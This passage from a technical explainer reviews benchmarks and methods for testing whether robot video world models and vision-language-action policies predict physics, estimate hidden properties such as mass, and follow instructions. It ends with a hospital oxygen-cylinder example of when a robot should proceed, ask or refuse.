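*Physics-IQ* tests how well video models predict physical events. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model receives the opening of a video, or a single frame from it, and generates the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much things move. Two real takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so the researchers defined a score of 100 as the level of agreement between them. The best of eight models scored 29.5.

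They also measured realism by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that accepts video, to identify the generated video in a pair. Gemini was right 55.6 per cent of the time for OpenAI's Sora, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. This was the lowest rate of the eight models, so Sora's videos were the most realistic by this measure, but they also had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across the eight models, realism and physics score were not significantly correlated.

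That result is weaker than it sounds, because with eight models a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. Sora also lost points for cutting between shots, which is more a failure to follow the prompt than an error in physics. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. After they corrected these problems and revised the scoring, the ranking of six newer models changed considerably. The best average in their main comparison was still only 34.8.

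Their audit also found that, with the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and averaged 15.7 in April 2026. A score therefore applies to a model on a particular date, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet should repeat its tests regularly.

Research on robots gives stronger evidence that a video's realism and its physical accuracy should be judged separately. *WorldArena* (2026) found that commercial video generators led on visual quality but improved little on robot-specific measures. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), two world models built for robots beat the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 by more than a factor of three on the accuracy of predicted paths. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) converted generated videos into robot actions and ran them in a simulator. Videos from different models all scored near the maximum on a common plausibility test,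 but differed clearly in whether a robot could carry out what they showed. Some of those failures may come from the conversion rather than the video model, since the frame-swapping experiments showed that converting video to actions adds errors.

### Faults in generated robot videos

For *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) collected 239 tasks from 12 robot datasets and had five models generate 761 videos of them. Two people independently labelled each video for five faults, then settled their disagreements. The table gives the percentage of each model's videos with each fault. The first three models are built for robotics and the other two are general video generators.

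| Model | Object moves untouched | Object appears, doubles or vanishes | Solid objects pass through each other | Robot's rigid parts bend | Rigid object changes shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 |
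| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 |

Cosmos3 Nano has the fewest faults in four of the five columns, but in about one in five of its videos an object still moves before anything touches it. If that object is an oxygen cylinder, the forecast is useless for deciding how to grip it. Small differences between the models mean little, because Cosmos3 Nano generated videos for all 239 tasks and the other models for about 130 each.

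Labelling by hand is too slow for a working robot, so the researchers also built an automatic checker that combines object tracking and 3D geometry with questions to a vision-language model. Given one faulty and one sound video, it ranks the faulty one as worse about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon judging from 16 frames. The checker also flags between 8 and 18 per cent of real recordings, depending on the fault, so a robot that used it to screen forecasts would discard many sound ones.

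Camera position also matters. *WorldPhy* (2026) scored 13 world models, and the six with the best overall scores each did worst on views from the robot's wrist. A hospital whose robot plans using a wrist camera should therefore ask for scores from that view.

### Changing the action

A video can be free of all five faults and still show the wrong outcome. For example, it might show a smooth lift when the real gripper would have dropped the cylinder. To test for this, the engineer keeps the starting image the same and changes the action.

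*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends including tests in which the actions are shuffled, wrong or missing. If the forecast hardly changes, the model is ignoring the action. Parts of the scene that the action cannot affect should stay the same.

*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on actions that should fail. Each is a successful robot movement spoiled in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly, releasing too early or tilting the wrist. The paper defines a model's optimism bias as the share of these actions for which its video shows success, from 0 if the model always shows the failure to 1 if it never does.

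They suspect that the bias comes from training data made up mostly of successes. On their account, the forecast behaves like a product of two factors, one for what usually happens in such a scene and another for what this action would do. Suppose that 95 per cent of lifts in the training data succeeded, which gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of success. If a weak grip makes failure four times as likely as success, the combined odds are still 19 to 4, and the model gives the lift an 83 per cent chance. (These numbers are invented.)

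Across 12 model configurations, Yang, Shen and colleagues found that optimism bias was pervasive, that visual quality poorly predicted whether a model followed the action, and that larger models did not reliably follow actions better. The size of the bias is less certain, because the text and the table of their pilot study give different rates for the same models. A model can also show a low bias because its videos are too garbled to show a recognisable success, so the benchmark tests basic physical consistency first.

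### Changing a physical property

The next test changes a hidden property while keeping the image and the action the same. For the oxygen errand, the engineer could tell the model that a cylinder weighs 3.9 kg, then that it weighs 12.4 kg, and ask it to predict the result of the same push each time. Ignoring friction, the lighter cylinder should accelerate 3.2 times as much. A slow lift would be a poor test because it can look the same whatever the cylinder weighs.

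In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on four video generators. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair shared an image and a task. One description matched the picture, while the other gave an unexpected viscosity, surface, elasticity or mass. For example, one prompt described tea as thick as molasses in an ordinary teapot. People rated whether the 119 usable videos with unexpected properties looked physically plausible and whether they showed the stated property.

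Of the 47 plausible videos, 34 (72 per cent) ignored the property. One model, MAGI, whose robot often barely moves, produced 21 of those 34. Without MAGI, half of the plausible videos ignored the property. Of the 28 videos that followed the property, 15 looked implausible, so 13 of 119 videos passed both tests. All four models poured the thick tea as if it were ordinary tea.

Only five of the 30 scenarios concerned mass, the property that matters most to someone moving cylinders, so the results offer little evidence for that task. The models also received the property in words, so the results don't show how well generators that take mass, friction or force as a separate numerical input would do.

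### Checking stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 90 of every 100 events with a predicted probability of 90 per cent do occur. To check this, the engineer groups forecasts by predicted probability and counts how many of the events in each group occurred. Here are invented results for 1,000 loaded turns.

| Stated chance that the load stays upright | Turns | Stayed upright | Actual rate |
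|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| 90% | 150 | 126 | 84% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the first and last columns, weighted by the number of turns. Here it is only 2.5 percentage points, but in the top row the model predicted 8 falls and there were 24. A robot would treat these turns as safe, so an engineer should look at the high-confidence forecasts separately.

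A model needs more than calibration to be useful. Loads stayed upright in 93.2 per cent of all these turns, so a model that always predicted 93.2 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between two corners. A model can also be calibrated over all turns but overconfident about tall loads, if it is underconfident about short ones.

Video models rarely output a probability, so the engineer has to estimate it by generating many videos from the same starting point and counting how many show a fall. 100 videos are too few to estimate a risk of one in a thousand reliably. *Physics-IQ*, *RoboProbe* and *PhysicsLENS* score individual videos, so good scores on them would not establish that a model is calibrated. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, list measuring uncertainty among the field's open problems.

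### Why planners find the model's mistakes

All these tests use actions that were chosen without the model's predictions. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action can look best because it is good or because the model overrates it. Even if the model's errors average zero over all actions, it will tend to overrate the one the planner selects.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 ways of taking a corner. 900 of them resemble the training data and have a true success rate of 70 per cent, which the model predicts with errors that have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The other 100 are unfamiliar, with a true success rate of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest predicted success rate will be about 76 per cent among the familiar turns and about 88 per cent among the unfamiliar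 ones, so the planner will usually choose an unfamiliar turn that works half the time.

Searching over more candidates makes this worse because it creates more chances of a large error. The controller that made half-formed fireballs vanish had exploited errors of this kind. Optimism bias adds to the problem because the errors then don't average to zero even before the search.

One response is to train several models on the same data, each from a different random start. Such an ensemble tends to agree where the data are plentiful and to disagree where they are scarce. The planner can then subtract a penalty for disagreement:

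score = average predicted success − λ · (standard deviation across the models)

The number λ sets how cautious the robot is. Suppose five models predict success rates of 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77 per cent for a familiar turn, and 95, 92, 90, 88 and 55 per cent for a shortcut. The shortcut has the higher average, 84 against 75. With λ = 1, the robot chooses the familiar turn, which scores about 74 to the shortcut's 69. With λ = 0.5, it chooses the shortcut, by 77 to 74. The right value depends on how well the models' disagreement predicts their actual error, which the engineer has to measure.

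Models trained on the same data have the same gaps. If that data includes no tall loads, all five may wrongly predict that a tall load will stay upright. They may also all use the average of two possible weights, which a penalty for disagreement would not catch. A large penalty can make the robot avoid anything new, including the only safe way round an obstacle. Running five models one after another would also increase V-JEPA 2-AC's planning time from 16 seconds per action to 80.

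Whatever the penalty, the engineer should repeat the calibration check on actions that the planner chose. A model that correctly predicts 95 per cent of an operator's turns may correctly predict far fewer of the turns its own planner chooses.

### What a capable robot must have learned

A VLA gives no forecast to check. Its supplier might argue that a policy that handles so many tasks must understand the physics anyway, and a theorem partly supports this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices alone.

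The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, the probabilities must not change over time, and there must be at least two actions. The agent follows a fixed rule from its history and goal to an action. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, with n greater than 1. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most:

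|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. The agent's first move shows which alternative is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability, just as a series of bets reveals the odds a gambler believes in. The goals must take several steps, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without having learned anything about the probabilities.

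The theorem answers part of Rodney Brooks's case against world models, since no robot can be competent at long tasks in general without one. It doesn't show that a particular robot is safe. A supplier would first have to show that the robot's policy meets the competence condition, and current policies fail many unfamiliar tasks. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, but their experiment used a small simulated environment with 20 states and doesn't guarantee the same result in a hospital. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

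The assumption that the agent sees everything excludes properties it can't see, such as the weight of a closed cylinder. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove this assumption.

The bound is also weakest for rare events, relative to their probability. For an agent that handles 51 subgoals with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for an event with a true probability of 0.5, and at most 0.021 for a fall with a true probability of 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so the agent could meet every condition of the theorem while treating the fall as impossible. To bring the error down to a tenth of the true probability, the agent would have to be equally competent at sequences of about 22,000 subgoals. It would be much easier to measure how often a loaded trolley tips by driving it round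 the corner a few hundred times.

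## Measuring the conditions a camera cannot show

A test drive like that covers only one load, so the robot has to find out again what it is carrying on the next errand. A policy whose only input is the image will lift a 3.9 kg size D cylinder and an identical-looking 12.4 kg one with the same motion, although the heavier one needs about three times the force.

A larger vision model can't remove this ambiguity, because two identical images contain the same information. More training data can improve the model's estimate of how common each weight is, and a better camera might make a label or a gauge legible.

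In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had simulated robots look for the one empty cup among four opaque ones. Three VLAs succeeded in 0, 4 and 23 per cent of trials, so the best did about as well as picking at random. The researchers' own system, which lifts cups to weigh them, succeeded in 78 per cent. The comparison favours their system somewhat, because the simulator gave the exact mass after any proper lift.

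### Guessing, lifting, squeezing and pushing

General knowledge is the easiest evidence to get, because the robot can use it before touching anything. A vision-language model can recognise a soft-drink can and give a typical weight. Lin and colleagues tested how accurate such guesses are by having a model estimate the masses of five objects weighing between 13 and 963 grams. They then gave it more information.

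| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model with the image | 152 g |
| Model with the image and joint torques | 193 g |
| Model with the image and the object's name | 217 g |
| Model with the image, torques and name | 135 g |
| Formula applied to the joint torques | 38 g |

None of the additions gave a statistically significant improvement over the image alone. The torque readings did contain the answer, since a short formula extracted it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has trouble turning physical measurements into quantities. Torques are also hard to interpret without the arm's pose, because a given torque corresponds to twice the mass at half the reach.

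Suppose that holding an object still adds 11.8 newton metres to the torque at the robot's shoulder, and that the object is 0.6 metres away horizontally. The extra torque is the object's weight times that distance, so its mass is:

m = 11.8 / (9.81 × 0.6) ≈ 2.0 kg

An arm has several joints, and each gives its own reading. The PhysCaP formula combines them:

m = (J · Δτ) / (g |J|²)

Here Δτ lists the extra torque at each joint and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For each joint, J lists how far the hand would rise per unit of angle if that joint alone turned slightly. For a shoulder with a horizontal axis, this is the horizontal reach, so with one joint the formula reduces to the calculation above. With several joints, it gives the single mass that best fits all the readings. The robot records the torques with an empty gripper, picks up the object, returns to the same pose, waits for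 the vibration to settle and records them again. Subtracting the first set from the second removes the torque due to the arm's own weight.

An error of 38 grams would be small enough for estimating how much oxygen is left in a cylinder, since that much oxygen lasts about two minutes at 15 litres a minute. However, the hospital would have to know each cylinder's empty weight just as accurately. The formula also hasn't been tested on anything as heavy as a small CD cylinder, because the heaviest test object weighed less than 1 kg.

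A torque reading at one joint gives only the product of weight and distance. A 2.0 kg object with its centre of mass 0.60 metres from the joint produces about the same reading as a 1.8 kg object at 0.66 metres. A wrist sensor that measures both force and torque can separate the two quantities. The force gives the weight, and dividing the torque by the weight gives the horizontal distance from the wrist to the centre of mass.

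The height of the centre of mass affects how easily a cylinder tips, and the robot has to tilt the cylinder to measure this height. If tilting an upright 12.4 kg cylinder by 10 degrees adds 6.3 newton metres at the wrist, the centre of mass is about 30 cm above or below the grip, and the direction of the torque shows which.

To measure stiffness, the PhysCaP robot closes its gripper in small steps until the force rises. It then opens the gripper slightly to check that the force falls again, because friction inside the gripper can look like contact. Finally, it squeezes harder and calculates stiffness from how much the force rises with distance. In tests with 50 squeezes of each fruit, the readings for a ripe avocado never overlapped with those for two hard ones.

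To measure friction, the robot has to push the object sideways. Sliding a box across a level floor at a steady speed takes a force equal to the box's weight times the friction coefficient. A push of about 37 newtons would fit either a 12.4 kg box with a coefficient of 0.30 or a 3.9 kg box with a coefficient of 0.97. The robot can tell the two apart by pushing harder, because an extra 10 newtons accelerates the light box at about 2.6 metres per second squared and the heavy one at about 0.8.

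### Combining a reading with a guess

Suppose a vision-language model guessed 3 kg for the object that the robot has just weighed, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The torque reading gave 2.0 kg, and an error of about 1.2 newton metres in the torque gives it a standard deviation of 0.2 kg. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its variance:

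m = (3/1² + 2/0.2²) / (1/1² + 1/0.2²) = 53/26 ≈ 2.04 kg

The new standard deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.20 kg. The reading mostly determines the average because it has 25 times the weight of the guess.

Suppose the model had given the same guess a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The combined estimate would be 2.8 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.09 kg. If the object weighs 2 kg, that estimate is wrong by 0.8 kg, far more than its standard deviation suggests. The robot could catch the mistake by comparing the guess and the reading before combining them. They are 4.5 standard deviations apart, which should almost never happen if both stated errors are right.

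The guess for a size D cylinder should have two spikes, at 3.9 kg and 12.4 kg, rather than a bell curve. A reading close to one spike all but rules out the other. *Phys2Real* (2025) also weights a model's guesses and the robot's own experience by their uncertainty. In tests on real robots, this worked better than training a policy on many randomly chosen physical values.

*Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) applies Bayesian updating to simulated doors, drawers, lids and taps. A vision-language model predicts from a picture how each part moves, how far it travels, which forces resist it and what might lock it. The robot then revises these predictions as it pushes. Whatever the model predicts about a force such as a spring, the robot starts with a probability between 5 and 95 per cent that the force is present, so touch can overturn a wrong prediction.

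For one kind of soft-close door, the model estimated a 45 per cent chance that a damper was present. The robot succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts when it assumed that any damper with a probability below 50 per cent was absent, and in all 80 when it used 45 per cent as its starting probability. But over all 400 attempts with five kinds of object, keeping the probabilities led to five more successes in one comparison and three fewer in another.

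Overconfident distance estimates reduced performance more. On 114 tasks in the kitchens used for development, the robot completed 57 when it used the model's ranges for how far each part would travel and 80 when it ignored the model's numbers. Mabrok explains that the robot had relied on a guess that a part's stop was far away, then hit a nearer one. He then kept each guess but widened its standard deviation to at least half the guessed distance, and the robot completed 91. With the same setting in new kitchens, it completed 94 of 117 tasks, compared with 115 when it was given the details of every part in advance.

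### Deciding whether to test, and how

A test action takes time and can cause harm. Mabrok's rule is to run a test only if:

average chance of success after the test − cost of time − cost of risk > chance of success now

Suppose 80 per cent of a hospital's size D cylinders are the light kind, and a lift fails when the robot prepares for the wrong weight. If the robot lifts without testing the weight first, it succeeds at most 80 per cent of the time. A slow trial lift is worthwhile if it raises the success rate to 98 per cent and its drawbacks are equivalent to losing 5 percentage points. If every cylinder were light, the trial would waste time. If a patient is breathing from the cylinder, even a gentle tug may be too risky.

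On 40 unfamiliar valves, Mabrok's robot succeeded 98 per cent of the time when it could run tests and 61 per cent when it couldn't, because an instruction to open a valve "halfway" doesn't specify where the valve stops. A policy that imitated a teacher who already knew each valve's properties succeeded only 36 per cent of the time. This result matters for VLAs trained on demonstrations, because a porter who already knows which cylinders are heavy never shows the robot how to find out.

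The direction of a test also matters. Mabrok proves that a robot cannot separate a constant load from friction while it moves a part in only one direction. Suppose the robot pushes a trolley up a ramp at a steady speed with 50 newtons. The force could be all friction, or 30 newtons of gravity and 20 of friction. The robot can find out by letting the trolley roll slowly back. If it has to hold the trolley back with 10 newtons, then:

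load = (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 newtons

friction = (50 − 10) / 2 = 20 newtons

A robot that attributed all 50 newtons to friction would push the trolley down the ramp with 50 newtons when it should hold the trolley back with 10, an error of 60 newtons, or twice the load.

In the simulated tests, the robot attempted 320 tasks with parts that move in two ways. When it had no starting guess, a short reversal of this kind raised the number of successes from 253 to 283. With the vision-language model's guesses, successes rose from 272 to 290. The guesses therefore helped much less once the robot had measured the load.

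A robot cannot always tell by pushing why an object won't move. A jammed trolley wheel feels the same as a brake the robot hasn't noticed, so the robot has to look again. Mabrok's vision-language model missed that 27 drawers had to be lifted before they were pulled. After the robot tried to pull them open and failed, the model identified the missing lift from a closer picture every time.

General knowledge can help the robot choose which of several objects to test. In a real-world trial, the PhysCaP robot had to find an empty can among four, two sealed and two with straws. Weighing all four took 397 seconds on average. A version that skipped the sealed cans took 257 seconds and found the empty can just as reliably. That is still more than four minutes, which may be too slow for a nurse who asked for the quickest way.

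### Estimating properties during the task

A robot that can estimate the load as it works does not need a separate weighing step. In *ViTacPhys*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this from vision and touch. One person wearing fingertip pressure sensors and a wrist camera picked up 60 everyday objects, producing 1,800 recordings. The network takes one second of recording and a description that a language model writes from pictures taken before contact. It then predicts a stiffness value and classifies mass and friction as low, medium or high.

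For new objects from familiar categories, the network got the mass class right 87.5 per cent of the time and the friction class 97.5 per cent. Mass accuracy fell to 66 per cent without either the images or the pressure maps, and to 54 per cent with the written description alone. When the researchers trained the network on only one object from each category, mass accuracy fell to 49 per cent, so the network needs training on varied objects.

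The harder test used a real robot hand and six pairs of objects that looked similar but had different properties. After further training on robot data, the network classified mass correctly 78 per cent of the time. A grasping policy that used its estimates lifted and held the object in 83 per cent of 36 trials, including some in which it visibly squashed a soft object. It made clean grasps in 14 more trials than ACT, a similar policy without the estimates, a difference of 38.9 percentage points. Giving the policy the true properties added only three successful lifts. The results are promising, but an estimate such as "high mass" is too vague to set a lifting force.

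*SplitAdapter* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates the load on a humanoid robot that carries boxes. A network uses the last 50 time steps of observations and actions to estimate the box's mass and the probability that the robot is holding it. These estimates adjust the internal signals of a fixed carrying policy. The boxes weighed between 0.5 and 5 kg in training, and 2, 4 and 6 kg in the tests.

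| Test | Original policy | With SplitAdapter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all weights | 71 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Real robot, all weights | 16 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Real robot, 6 kg | 2 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The original policy often lifted the heavy box but then lost its grip or balance while carrying it. The mass estimate doesn't explain the whole improvement, because SplitAdapter also corrects for differences between the simulated robot and the real one. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real robot and its box, but a hospital corridor is unlikely to have such cameras. *AdaptManip* (Byrd, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by estimating the box's position from the robot's own camera and joint readings, even when the robot's arms block the view.

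The robot's own arm can obscure a measurement. In Mabrok's simulation, the robot completed 354 of 366 tasks when its force acted directly on each part, but only 247 when it applied the force through an arm with inertia and friction.

### Getting the estimate to the motors

The simplest way to use an estimate is to give it to the policy as an extra input. The policy must be trained with that input. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on the true properties with random noise added, so that it would tolerate wrong estimates. Some VLAs, such as ForceVLA, take force readings as input instead.

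A planner can treat the estimate as a constraint. Mabrok's robot limits its speed as a drawer approaches the point where it might stop:

v ≤ √(2ad)

Here a is the robot's braking deceleration, and d is the distance to a point chosen so that the robot estimates only a 1 per cent chance of a stop before it. If the robot can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared and d is 10 cm, the speed limit is about 0.32 metres per second. If d were instead the distance to the robot's best guess of where the stop is, say 40 cm, the limit would be 0.63 metres per second, and the drawer could hit a stop at 10 cm while still moving at 0.55. Near the stop, the robot uses a slow creeping speed instead of the formula, since otherwise the drawer would never reach the stop. How well the limit protects the drawer depends on how accurate the robot's probabilities are.

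The estimate can also set a controller parameter. Mabrok's controller makes its corrections stronger in proportion to the estimated inertia, so a heavy door responds about as quickly as a light one. A hospital robot could similarly set its holding force to 38 or 122 newtons after a trial lift.

SplitAdapter's mass estimate settles only after the box has left the ground, so the robot has to make its first pull without it. For the first second of motion, Mabrok's robot acts on whichever plausible explanation has it move the part most slowly. This is a sensible default for an unfamiliar cylinder too.

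Delay also reduces the value of asking a vision-language model. Over 242 simulated kitchen tasks with a 30-second limit, Mabrok's robot completed 199 when the model took 2 seconds to answer and 177 when it took 10. The robot completed 188 with a single extra look that took no time. These differences were not statistically significant when Mabrok used kitchens instead of tasks as the unit of analysis. The language model in ViTacPhys also takes about 10 seconds to produce its description, but the robot gets it before the grasp begins.

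Leaving out the uncertainty causes a different problem. SplitAdapter multiplies its mass estimate by the probability that the robot is holding the box. The result is 3 kg both when the robot is certain to be holding a 3 kg box and when there is a 50 per cent chance that it is holding a 6 kg one. The policy cannot distinguish the two cases from this number alone, though its other inputs may help.

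The right action can depend on how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose a gripper can safely hold 5 kg and the best estimate of a cylinder's mass is 4.5 kg. With a standard deviation of 0.2 kg, the chance that the cylinder is too heavy is about 0.6 per cent, and the robot can probably lift it. With a standard deviation of 1 kg, the chance is 31 per cent, and the robot should weigh the cylinder again or leave it on the floor. A controller that receives only the 4.5 kg estimate would lift the cylinder in both cases.

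## Following the instruction, questioning it or refusing it

A robot that has weighed its load correctly can still carry the wrong cylinder if it doesn't do what the nurse asked. Experiments since 2025 show that many VLAs repeat a familiar motion instead of following the instruction.

### Whether the words change the action

Many published VLA scores come from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in the frame-swapping experiments. LIBERO tests a model on its training tasks, with the same instructions and objects and only tiny shifts in where the objects start. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5 with larger changes to the objects' appearance and position, the wording of the instructions, the task and the background. Success rates above 90 per cent fell to zero under some changes, especially when objects had moved or the task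 was different. π0.5 did somewhat better, scoring 38 per cent on one group of tasks with moved objects where the other two scored zero.

Some trials suggest why. Told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a robot picked up a can of alphabet soup that stood in the dressing's place. When nothing was there, it closed its gripper on air. When the instruction was "xxx", it made nearly the same movement.

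*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in a larger set of models. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average across ten models, a smaller drop than five of the six other kinds of change caused. The researchers suspected that the words had little effect on what the models did, so they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, a blank instruction. On one group of tasks, it succeeded about as often as before. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

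In *LIBERO-Para* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues tested seven model configurations on 4,092 reworded instructions. Success fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 points, which shows that the models do not ignore words altogether. The wording mattered mostly because the ten tasks used all start from the same scene, so only the words reveal which task to do. In most other LIBERO tasks, the arrangement of objects reveals the task.

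*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. When every instruction was replaced by a phrase such as "do something", π0.5 still succeeded in 56 per cent of the object tasks and 73 per cent of the long ones. On the ten tasks that share a scene, it succeeded in 11 per cent, about what a robot would score by picking one of them at random. The paper's method raises π0's average on this test from 26 to 65 per cent. That counts as an improvement on the benchmark, but a nurse who said only "do something" wouldn't want the robot to move the oxygen.

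In LIBERO-Para, changing the name of the object caused the most trouble. Replacing it with a common synonym, such as "range" for "stove", lowered success by 20 to 51 points, depending on the model. Success averaged 83 per cent when the instruction kept the original verb, but about 48 per cent when it only hinted at the task, as in "The stove is still off". A nurse might well use either kind of wording, calling the cylinders "bottles" or just mentioning that ward 4 is low on oxygen. In most configurations, over 85 per cent of failures were movements far from any successful one, which suggests that the robot was attempting the wrong task rather than doing the right one badly.

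In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for both sets of results: the instruction selects a motion the model learned in training, and the model then uses camera images to adjust that motion to the scene. They changed the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5 and labelled what the robot did. In 291 of these trials the familiar behaviour was no longer valid, but the robot still produced a familiar behaviour in 87 per cent of them. In nine trials they swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time the robot adjusted for the shift, then went for whichever object was now in the remembered place. A smooth, well-aimed grasp is therefore poor evidence that a robot has understood the request.

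Chen and colleagues also corrected how LIBERO-PRO passes instructions to the models, so the original scores may not be fully reliable. With the correction, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 still scored at least 42 points below their normal scores when objects swapped places or the task changed.

### Newer models and what improves them

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) compares four existing models with its own on LIBERO-PRO. The table gives each model's success rate in per cent, averaged over four groups of tasks.

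| Model | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47 | 59 | 6 | 1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 74 | 91 | 0 | 20 |
| X-VLA | 79 | 83 | 6 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 86 | 95 | 27 | 25 |
| CounterAlign | 81 | 97 | 41 | 41 |

A robot can score well in the first two columns by repeating a motion from training, but not in the last two, where even the best model fails more than half the time. CounterAlign's gains in those two columns come from pairing recorded movements with the wrong instructions, which gives the model examples of what not to do.

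Chen and colleagues instead trained π0.5 on mirrored scenes, in which the same instruction requires a different movement. Success with swapped objects rose from 36 to 59 per cent. On a real arm, their method raised success at unfamiliar positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40 with the same number of demonstrations. In their first attempt, they mirrored one group of tasks from front to back, which left the main landmarks in much the same part of the image, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. A hospital that collects its own training data should therefore record the same request in store rooms with visibly different layouts. More recordings of one layout would probably add little, because π0.5 stayed at least 34 points below its normal score on swapped objects and changed tasks no matter how much of the original data Chen and colleagues used. *What Matters* (2026),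 a survey of robot learning, also attributes the failures to learned shortcuts, on the grounds that these robots go wrong at the start, before small errors can build up.

Some recent models handle rewording well. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 per cent success with reworded instructions on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 26.8 per cent for the original OpenVLA. But these rewordings don't change the required movement, so a buyer would also want scores for changed tasks.

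The choice of test matters too. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six models that all scored between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent on ordinary LIBERO. On LIBERO-Para they ranged from 51 to 82 per cent. One of them, Cosmos Policy, scored 89 per cent on LIBERO-Plus's rewordings and 70.5 on LIBERO-Para's, so its supplier could truthfully quote either. (Wang and colleagues treat the Cosmos Policy results as provisional.)

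A builder can also keep freely worded instructions from reaching the action model. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a high-level planner that handles variations in wording before they reach the part that moves the arm. This should suit a hospital where the robot has a short list of jobs, although the planner then has to interpret each instruction correctly.

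### Four situations behind one sentence

A robot that understands every word of "take the oxygen cylinders to ward 4 by the quickest way" still can't tell from the words alone whether it should go. Depending on the situation, the instruction may be clear and feasible, ambiguous, physically impossible, or feasible but harmful.

Suppose the only cylinders waiting are four full ones on a trolley in the gas store. The robot has weighed the trolley, the load is within its limits and the corridor is open. It should set off without asking, perhaps announcing where it is going so that the nurse can correct it.

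Now suppose there are also two spare cylinders on ward 3. The robot has to recognise that both groups match the instruction and work out what would happen if it chose wrongly. It doesn't need to ask about every ambiguity. If the nurse wants two of six identical full cylinders, any two will do. If she wants full ones, the robot can read the gauges. It should ask when the choice matters and only she knows the answer. "The four in the gas store or the two on ward 3?" is a better question than "Are you sure?", which a nurse who doesn't know about the second group would answer with yes.

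The request is physically impossible if the cylinder is BOC's largest, at 68.6 kg, and the robot can lift 5 kg. To recognise this, the robot needs to know its own lifting limit and estimate the load. It should then say that the cylinder is too heavy, without trying to lift it, and offer something it can do, such as calling a porter. If it doesn't know the weight yet, it should measure it before deciding whether to refuse.

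Current VLAs are badly equipped to decide whether to follow, question or refuse an instruction. The robot that grasped at air hadn't checked that the object existed. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made objects heavier in 23 simulated tasks and signalled the change in the instruction or the image, for example by describing a pot as full of coffee. Success fell, and three of the six models lifted the heavier objects much as before. The other three moved differently, but they were reacting to the new words or pixels rather than to the weight, and none of them lifted heavy objects more slowly.

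In the harmful case, a patient is breathing from one of the cylinders. The robot could pick it up and deliver it without a single physical error. SayCan's value function might even rate the grasp highly, because it estimates only whether a skill will succeed. The robot has to know that someone depends on the cylinder, which neither its weight nor its contents would reveal. It should leave the cylinder connected, tell the nurse why and offer to fetch another. The reason matters because she may not know that the cylinder is in use. (Who may overrule a robot about a patient's treatment is a question about clinical orders.)

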